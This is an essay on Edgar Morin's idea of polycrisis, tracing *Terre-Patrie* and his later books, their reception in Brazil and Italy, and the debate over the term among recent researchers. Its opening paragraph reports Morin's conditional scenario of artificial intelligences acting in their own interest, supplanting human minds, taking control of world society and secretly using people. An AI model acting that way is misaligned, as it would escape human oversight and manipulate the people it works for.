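Morin (2001), in *L'Identité humaine*, the fifth volume of *La Méthode*, imagines artificial intelligences that divide tasks among themselves, act in the interest of their own community and use nanotechnology. A worldwide artificial nervous system, which he thinks the internet had begun, would allow them to supplant human minds and take control of the "société-monde" (world society). He mentions the computer scientist Bill Joy's idea that they might replace humanity altogether. Without going that far, he suggests that dominant machines might need human qualities they lack and use people without their suspecting it. He writes all of this in the conditional, as a scenario. His answer is the one he gave for technoscience in general. He writes in *Penser global* that an ethical, cultural and social metamorphosis must regulate and guide the biological, technical and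 computing one, a sentence that de Vulpian and Dupoux-Couturier (2019) use as an epigraph in *Homo sapiens à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle*.

### Metamorphosis and the "way"

*Terre-Patrie* uses the word "metamorphosis" for the change from small bands of hunters and gatherers to cities and states, but it became central to Morin's politics only later. The idea grew out of the argument about impasses. In *Realism and Utopia*, Morin (2006) writes that when a system can no longer solve its problems, "either it will collapse, or a new system will appear". The essay also argues that moral revolt can help people recognise reality before others do. In Morin's experience, people saw through Stalinism because they refused to put up with any more lies, not because they had refuted Marx's economics. Resistance can therefore be useful even when it fails, though moral revolt can also mislead,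 as Morin knew from his own years as a communist.

*La Voie* (2011) develops the idea of metamorphosis most fully. Morin had illustrated it in a 2010 article with a caterpillar, which destroys itself in its chrysalis while building a butterfly that is both a different creature and the same one. He prefers metamorphosis to revolution because it is just as radical but preserves life and inherited cultures. The word therefore combines the conserving and transforming that the 1993 book had set side by side.

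*La Voie* keeps the idea of polycrisis and gives more weight to a cognitive crisis, in which people lack the ways of thinking they need to understand what is happening to them. The 1993 chapter on thinking had already argued that the ability to think about a crisis shrinks as the crisis grows. Morin now adds a detailed discussion of reforms to politics, education, economic life, cities, farming, medicine, consumption and personal life, and hopes that scattered local initiatives will join to form a new way. He also rejects some either-or choices, arguing that societies should globalise some activities and bring others home, and let some sectors grow while others shrink.

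The reforms are meant to support one another, and the odds of the 1993 wager would improve if they did. Morin gives many examples of promising local projects but no evidence that they are multiplying faster than the damage they are supposed to repair. The comparison with a caterpillar doesn't provide that evidence, because a caterpillar follows an inherited programme that usually produces a butterfly, and a society has no such programme.

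The coronavirus pandemic was a danger that reached almost everyone within months. *Changeons de voie* (2020), which Morin wrote with the sociologist Sabah Abouessalam, draws lessons from it and then largely returns to the reforms of *La Voie*, with more attention to France. It argues more strongly for producing essential goods such as medicines and food closer to home. Morin observed that globalisation had created interdependence without solidarity, and that states had turned inward. These observations weaken the hope, expressed in 1993, that a shared danger would awaken a shared awareness.

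### "Too late": the texts of 2024

Morin published his bleakest restatement, *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée*, in *Le Monde* in January 2024 (Morin, 2024). He describes ecological, economic, political, social and civilisational crises that sustain one another, and adds the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the rivalry of the United States, Russia and China. He also warns of authoritarian governments that use computers to monitor whole populations, and calls the result neo-totalitarian. For Morin, the polycrisis has become the crisis of a humanity "qui n'arrive pas à devenir Humanité" (that cannot manage to become Humanity).

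Morin later blames technoscience more than he and Kern did in 1993. He calls scientific and technical progress the cause of the century's worst regressions, from the organisation of Auschwitz to the ecological crisis, though he adds that the thirst for profit drove it to produce the latter. This comes close to ranking the crises, which he and Kern refused to do in the original polycrisis passage.

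Most of the political programme is gone. The United Nations, once the intended centre of a federated planet, appears only as "increasingly disunited". Morin recalls that not long ago people could still consider a "changement de voie", the phrase behind his 2020 title, then adds, "It seems to be too late." Resistance remains, with or without hope. It begins in the mind, when people check information, accept uncertainty and refuse to blame a whole people for the acts of some. It continues in "oases", small communities with some independence in farming and their own networks of mutual aid. These can protect people and keep ideas alive, but they cannot regulate weapons or the world economy. In 1993, Morin and Kern had already written that the vanguard they hoped for might turn out to be only a small rearguard against barbarism.

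Morin's mood was less settled than the essay suggests. In *La Repubblica* the following month, Morin (2024) called for a regenerated humanism and wrote that in the human adventure everything that seemed impossible had become possible, for worse as well as for better. This goes further than the 1993 book, in which Morin and Kern recognized that many improbable hopes come to nothing. In July, when the far-right Rassemblement National was seeking a majority in the French parliament, he repeated the call for resistance and "oasis de fraternité" in a Libération interview, *Edgar Morin : «L'heure d'une nouvelle résistance est venue»* (2024).

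In another 2024 interview, Politique Internationale's *polycrises et nouvelle voie*, Morin connects the new danger to smartphones, e-mail and facial recognition. He also returns to the programme he had given up in the January essay. He speaks of "the vital need for a new way", refers readers to *La Voie*, and says that only this way can save them from neo-authoritarianism. He does not explain how it had become possible again, but he may have believed both that the change was necessary and that it would come too late.

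## How were the book and the word received?

*Terre-Patrie* and the word "polycrisis" have reached largely different audiences. Brazilian and Italian readers kept returning to the book, mostly with admiration. The word became famous in English after 2016 among politicians and researchers who seldom mention Morin.

### Translations and first readers

Paulo Neves's Brazilian translation of *Terre-Patrie* came out in 1995, two years after the Argentine one. The English translation, *Homeland Earth*, followed in February 1999. Hampton Press published it in a series on systems theory and complexity, so it probably reached specialists first. The *Journal of Conscious Evolution* printed the conclusion by Morin in 2005.

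Reviews from the book's first years are hard to find in French or English. Much of the press of 1993 is not freely available online, so critics may still have reviewed it. Publishers' praise survives, but it is weak evidence of how the book was received. The Spanish publisher Kairós, for example, calls *Tierra-patria* lucid and prophetic.

### Admirers in Brazil and Italy

The book's later reception is better documented. The Brazilian anthropologist Edgard de Assis Carvalho (2007), in *Da perdição à esperança*, asks whether a community of fate is achievable or merely utopian. He had reason to doubt it, since by his figures 1.2 billion people lived on less than a dollar a day and governments were far from meeting the UN's development goals for 2015. He proposes an ethic of sustainability, responsibility and hope, starting with ecological literacy at every level of education, and calls the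 conclusions of *Terre-Patrie* extremely current. This leaves open whether such a community is achievable, since an urgent hope may still be out of reach. He also blames global capitalism more directly than Morin and Kern do.

Souza's *Visita à Terra-Pátria de Edgar Morin* (2021) goes through the book's eight chapters in order and raises no real objection. She finds the chapter on the gospel of perdition the most provocative. She adds the failure of the Arab Spring to the lost hopes of 1989–1990, and remarks that compartmentalised thinking gave no warning of the coronavirus. But Morin and Kern promised only that complex thinking would prepare people to be surprised, not that it would let them foresee such events.

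Other Brazilian publications apply the book to teaching. The education researchers Moraes and Petraglia draw on it in *Epistemology of the Homeland Earth for a New Planetary Citizenship*, and a Spanish-language article in a Brazilian journal, *Tierra Pátria by Edgar Morin and Anne-Brigitte Kern* (2023), interprets it as a call for institutions to include more kinds of knowledge. Much of this praise comes from people close to Morin. Petraglia did postdoctoral work at the Centre Edgar Morin in Paris, and Carvalho (2008) describes identifying with more than Morin's ideas.

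Alfredo Pena-Vega, a researcher at the same Paris centre, applied the book to the pandemic in *A consciência da incerteza* (2021). Pena-Vega traces the phrase "community of fate" to Otto Bauer, an Austrian socialist known for his theory of nationality. If that is right, Morin took an idea Bauer had used to explain nations and applied it to the whole planet. Pena-Vega also argues that today's crises all result from a single, deeper crisis of meaning, in which people no longer know how to inhabit the Earth.

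Bellusci (2023) takes a similar approach in an Italian reassessment, *A trent’anni da “Terra-Patria” di Edgar Morin*, dating the polycrisis through crises of the economy in 2008, technoscience in 2020, and international law in 2022. He sees a habit of simplifying behind all three. In his account, remote experts breed resentment, demagogues turn it against science, and conspiracy theories then add simplifications of their own. He notes that governments slowed the world economy within months in 2020, which proved that politics can control it, yet they still arrive at climate conferences divided. He also cites the philosopher Mauro Ceruti, who sees the book's gospel of perdition and Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'* as two expressions of one gospel of fraternity.

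Pena-Vega and Bellusci both admire Morin and Kern's diagnosis, but they abandon its most distinctive claim, that no problem comes first. One treats meaning as the primary problem, and the other simplification.

On 3 June 2026, five days after Morin's death, President Emmanuel Macron led a national tribute at Les Invalides and called him a "planetary humanist, irreducibly French". Patel, in *Where the danger lies*, finds it strange that the French Republic claims him, and points out that Morin's last post shared an interview with the UN rapporteur for Palestine. But Macron's phrase suits the book in one way, because Morin and Kern wanted people to keep their national loyalties and add a planetary one.

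### From Brussels to Davos

By 2013 the sustainability scholar Mark Swilling was using "polycrisis" for crises in the global political economy that multiply one another's impact. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, introduced the word to a political audience in speeches from 2016, applying it to Europe's simultaneous troubles over migration, finance and Brexit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the historian Adam Tooze and researchers at the Cascade Institute in Canada used it for the combined effects of the war, climate change and the pandemic. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, who give this history in *Global polycrisis* (2024), say the word came into wide use only at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023.

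*Time* magazine called "polycrisis" "the buzzword of the day" when that Davos meeting opened, as Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025) recall in *Understanding polycrisis*. Davos was an unlikely place for Morin's word to succeed. Two years earlier, Pena-Vega had written that the capitalism of Davos had never taken exponential growth in a finite world into account, and never would.

According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026), "polycrisis", unlike "Anthropocene", became a policy slogan before returning to scholarship, which left it with conflicting meanings. This is a fair account of the English word but not of the Spanish one, which academics have used continuously since 1995, according to *From Crisology to Polycrisis*.

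Even *Polycrisis merits renewed ethos* (Morin and Pedretti, 2025), which Morin co-signed, says that he introduced the word in 1999, the year of the English translation. It also describes the polycrisis as a "cascade" in which climate change drives migration, migration feeds nationalism, nationalism weakens cooperation, and ecological collapse speeds up. That vocabulary is closer to the research of the 2020s than to the 1993 book.

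### A definition built on mechanisms

Lawrence and colleagues accept that the word had become a buzzword and try to give it a clear meaning. They define a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems", serious enough to damage humanity's prospects. By a crisis they mean a sudden event or series of events that seriously harms many people in a fairly short time.

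Their model begins with one system, such as world finance. They picture its condition as a ball in a basin. Negative feedbacks keep the ball near the bottom, while slow pressures, which they call stresses, make the basin shallower. A fast event, the trigger, can then knock the ball out, and the crisis lasts until the ball settles in the old basin or a new one. Before 2008, for example, banks held more and more opaque securities based on overpriced houses, which exposed them to the same losses. The collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger. The crisis ended when central banks rescued the major banks and cut rates, and the economy settled into slow growth with very low interest rates.

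Crises in several systems can become entangled in three ways. A common stress, such as climate heating, may weaken both food production and public health. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another. In an inter-systemic feedback, the second crisis in turn affects the first. Lawrence and colleagues fear such a feedback among economic turmoil, nationalist authoritarianism and failing international cooperation, which could end in mass violence.

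That loop resembles the one Morin and Kern drew between nationalism and economic disorder. In both accounts, danger also grows when amplifying feedback replaces corrective feedback, and nobody can resolve the crises one by one. But Morin and Kern diagnosed a civilisation, including its faith in progress and its habit of treating people as machine parts, while Lawrence and colleagues study eight global systems and the energy, matter, information and living organisms, such as viruses, that pass between them. They include ways of thinking as "worldviews", one kind of element among many, so reforming thought is no longer central to the remedy.

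Most of the nine problems on the 1993 list would not count as crises under the newer definition. The splitting of the world into nation-states and the distress of rich societies are slow conditions, so they would be stresses instead. Morin included opportunity in his definition of a crisis, but in the newer model it arises only at the end, if the ball happens to settle in a better basin.

In return, researchers can check the claims by looking for the trigger, measuring the stress, and testing whether a supposed feedback exists. Much of this work has not been done. Lawrence and colleagues leave the threshold of harm ambiguous, as Morin and Kern left their signs of crisis, and concede that today's crises are "certainly interconnected, although exactly how remains unclear".

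Mark and colleagues define a crisis differently, as a period of high and rising risk in which leaders must take urgent decisions. Their definition easily covers the Cuban Missile Crisis, whereas one based on actual harm has trouble including it because the nuclear exchange never happened. They also doubt that equilibrium is the right idea for societies and ecosystems, which never stop changing. Their emphasis on decision is close to the Greek *krisis* from which Morin had started in 1976, though they reach it through disaster studies.

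### How often researchers cite Morin

For the preprint *From Crisology to Polycrisis*, posted in June 2026, Mikael Mesnil-Duprat hand-coded 257 academic texts from 1993 to 2024 on 51 variables, including whether each text cites Morin and which theory it relies on. The share of texts explicitly citing Morin fell from 100% in 1993–2006 to 6% in 2022–2024. The share of the literature written in English rose from 40% in 1993–1999 to 83% in 2024. Google Scholar mentions of "polycrisis" grew from fewer than 100 a year before 2020 to more than 7,600 in 2025.

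The number of texts citing Morin may have grown even as their share fell. If the 6% also held for the mentions of 2025, about 450 of them would cite him, several times the yearly total of mentions before 2020. But a text can cite him without using his theory. Lawrence and colleagues, for example, quote the 1999 translation and then build on systems science. Mesnil-Duprat calls this "qualitative substitution", and it matters more than the missing citations.

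He thinks the English translation helped to hide the concept through three changes. It turned the noun *polycrise* into the adjective "polycrisical", rendered *inter-solidarité complexe* as "complex inter-solidarity", and dropped the noun *polycrise* from the part of the book on planetary agony. The first and third changes could well have hidden the concept, because a reader searching for "polycrisis" would have found little. The second is almost word for word, and it is hard to see how it hid anything. Most people who used the word after 2022 probably met it through Tooze or Davos, so a better translation would not have reached them.

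The preprint has one author, and he has not yet published the test of whether a second coder would reach the same results. He plans to report Cohen's kappa for a sample of the texts, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each judge 10% of the texts to be Morinian in theory. By chance alone they would agree on 82% of the texts (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they agreed on 90%, kappa would be only about 0.44, so high raw agreement can hide a lot of disagreement. The problem is small for citations, which anyone can look up, and larger for judgements about a text's theory. The coded data are still to come, and four checks of historical sources are unfinished, though Mesnil-Duprat says they do not affect his main results.

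### Fifty experts and thirty-three statements

In *More than a buzzword*, Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025), researchers linked to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, studied what specialists mean by "polycrisis". Using the Q-method, they asked fifty experts to rank 33 statements against one another on a fixed grid, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and then grouped the experts whose rankings were alike. The experts also explained their choices in interviews.

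The experts framed the polycrisis in four ways, which *More than a buzzword* labels analytical tractability, networked shocks, global governance and conceptual stringency. They disagreed about what drives the polycrisis, how predictable it is and what to do about it. Some stressed capitalism and the legacy of colonialism, some the connections through which shocks travel, and some the need for institutions to coordinate. They agreed that a polycrisis crosses sectors and borders, and all rejected the idea that the word is just a buzzword.

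That unanimity is weak evidence of wider agreement, because the researchers recruited people who had published on polycrisis, attended workshops about it or joined networks devoted to it. People who think the word is empty are unlikely to do any of these. Of the 166 people they contacted, 116 did not take part, and most participants live in Europe or North America. The four framings also account for only about half of the variation in the rankings.

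Delannoy and colleagues then draw on Morin's theory of crisis to propose that a polycrisis is a "metamorphic hinge", at which breakdown and transformation happen together. This makes opportunity part of the crisis again, whereas the Cascade definition had placed it at the end. The rankings do not test this interpretation, because an expert can believe that crises cross borders without believing that they prepare the way for a metamorphosis.

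### Is it only a buzzword?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner and the columnist Andreas Kluth dismissed the word in 2023. Drezner also linked it to neo-Malthusian thinking, which explains social trouble mainly by population growth and scarce resources. Michael Lawrence and colleagues reply that this misrepresents their argument. The neo-Malthusian label does not fit Morin and Kern either, since they discuss population and ecology alongside nationalism, lost faith and technoscience. In response to the charge that the word is empty, Lawrence argues in *Polycrisis: Why we must turn this meme into a big Idea* that established concepts are not enough and that research is needed before people can act effectively.

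A definition alone cannot settle the dispute, and the early findings are mixed. In *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025) found that shocks increasingly occurred together from 1970 until 2000, especially where conflict, climate and technological disruption overlapped. After that, the trend levelled off or declined in every region. The data stop in 2019, before the pandemic, and shocks can coincide without causing one another. Still, the result fits poorly with the view that crises have been accumulating ever faster.

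Kluth objects that intersecting crises are nothing new. Lawrence and colleagues agree that the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–2009 were polycrises too, and *Navigating polycrisis* finds others further back in history. They answer that the world is now far more connected. Air freight, for instance, grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020. The objection hardly applies to Morin and Kern, who begin their story in 1492 and claim novelty mainly for the threats of self-destruction since 1945.

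Some critics argue that people see links between largely unrelated crises, and that one crisis often prompts solutions to another. Mark and colleagues report this view and the term used for it, "polysolutions". The objection is strongest against the 1993 book, which describes causal chains without measuring them. Later researchers can at least answer it case by case.

### Capitalism, the global South and paralysis

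The economist Farwa Sial argues that talk of polycrisis obscures the capitalist interests at the root of the world's troubles. Lawrence and colleagues do blame neoliberal policies for making economies more alike, more connected and less protected. But they model these policies as pressures on a system, which makes it easy to overlook who gains from them. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space* likewise calls for the research programme to be more explicit about its politics. Albert (2025), in *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis*, moves towards an analysis inspired by the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci.

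The objection also challenges Morin and Kern's claim that no single problem comes first, since it makes capitalism the root of the others. They have a good answer in the Soviet Union, which abolished private capital and still built camps, planned to divert the Siberian rivers and produced Chernobyl. Capitalism therefore can't be the only source of such harm, though it could still be the main one today.

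A related complaint is that poor countries lived with overlapping disasters for generations before rich ones named them. The definition in Lawrence and colleagues is open to this criticism. They write that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering because these systems were stable, and so were not crises. This is consistent, but it excludes some of the longest suffering in the global South from the concept. The experts in *More than a buzzword* agreed that the polycrisis is not concentrated in the global North, though few of them live outside it. The criticism applies less to Morin and Kern, since conquest, the slave trade and failed development are central to their history. Even so, they mostly describe the people who suffered these things and seldom include their own accounts.

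Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist, objects that talk of polycrisis breeds paralysis, and proposes the word "polytunity" for the chance of deep change that the same disruptions bring. If everything is connected and no problem can be solved separately, it is hard to know where to begin. One reply is to seek measures that ease several problems together. *Adapting in polycrisis* presents secure access to land as such a polysolution for Arctic reindeer herders. Such a measure has to start somewhere in particular, and the phrase "addressed as a whole" tends to discourage that.

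Ang's word is closer to Morin's thinking than it may seem, since he held that dangers and opportunities grow together. Her objection applies most clearly to definitions that define a polycrisis by its harm. But it also partly applies to *Terre-Patrie*, which calls the situation logically desperate and can offer only a wager in response.
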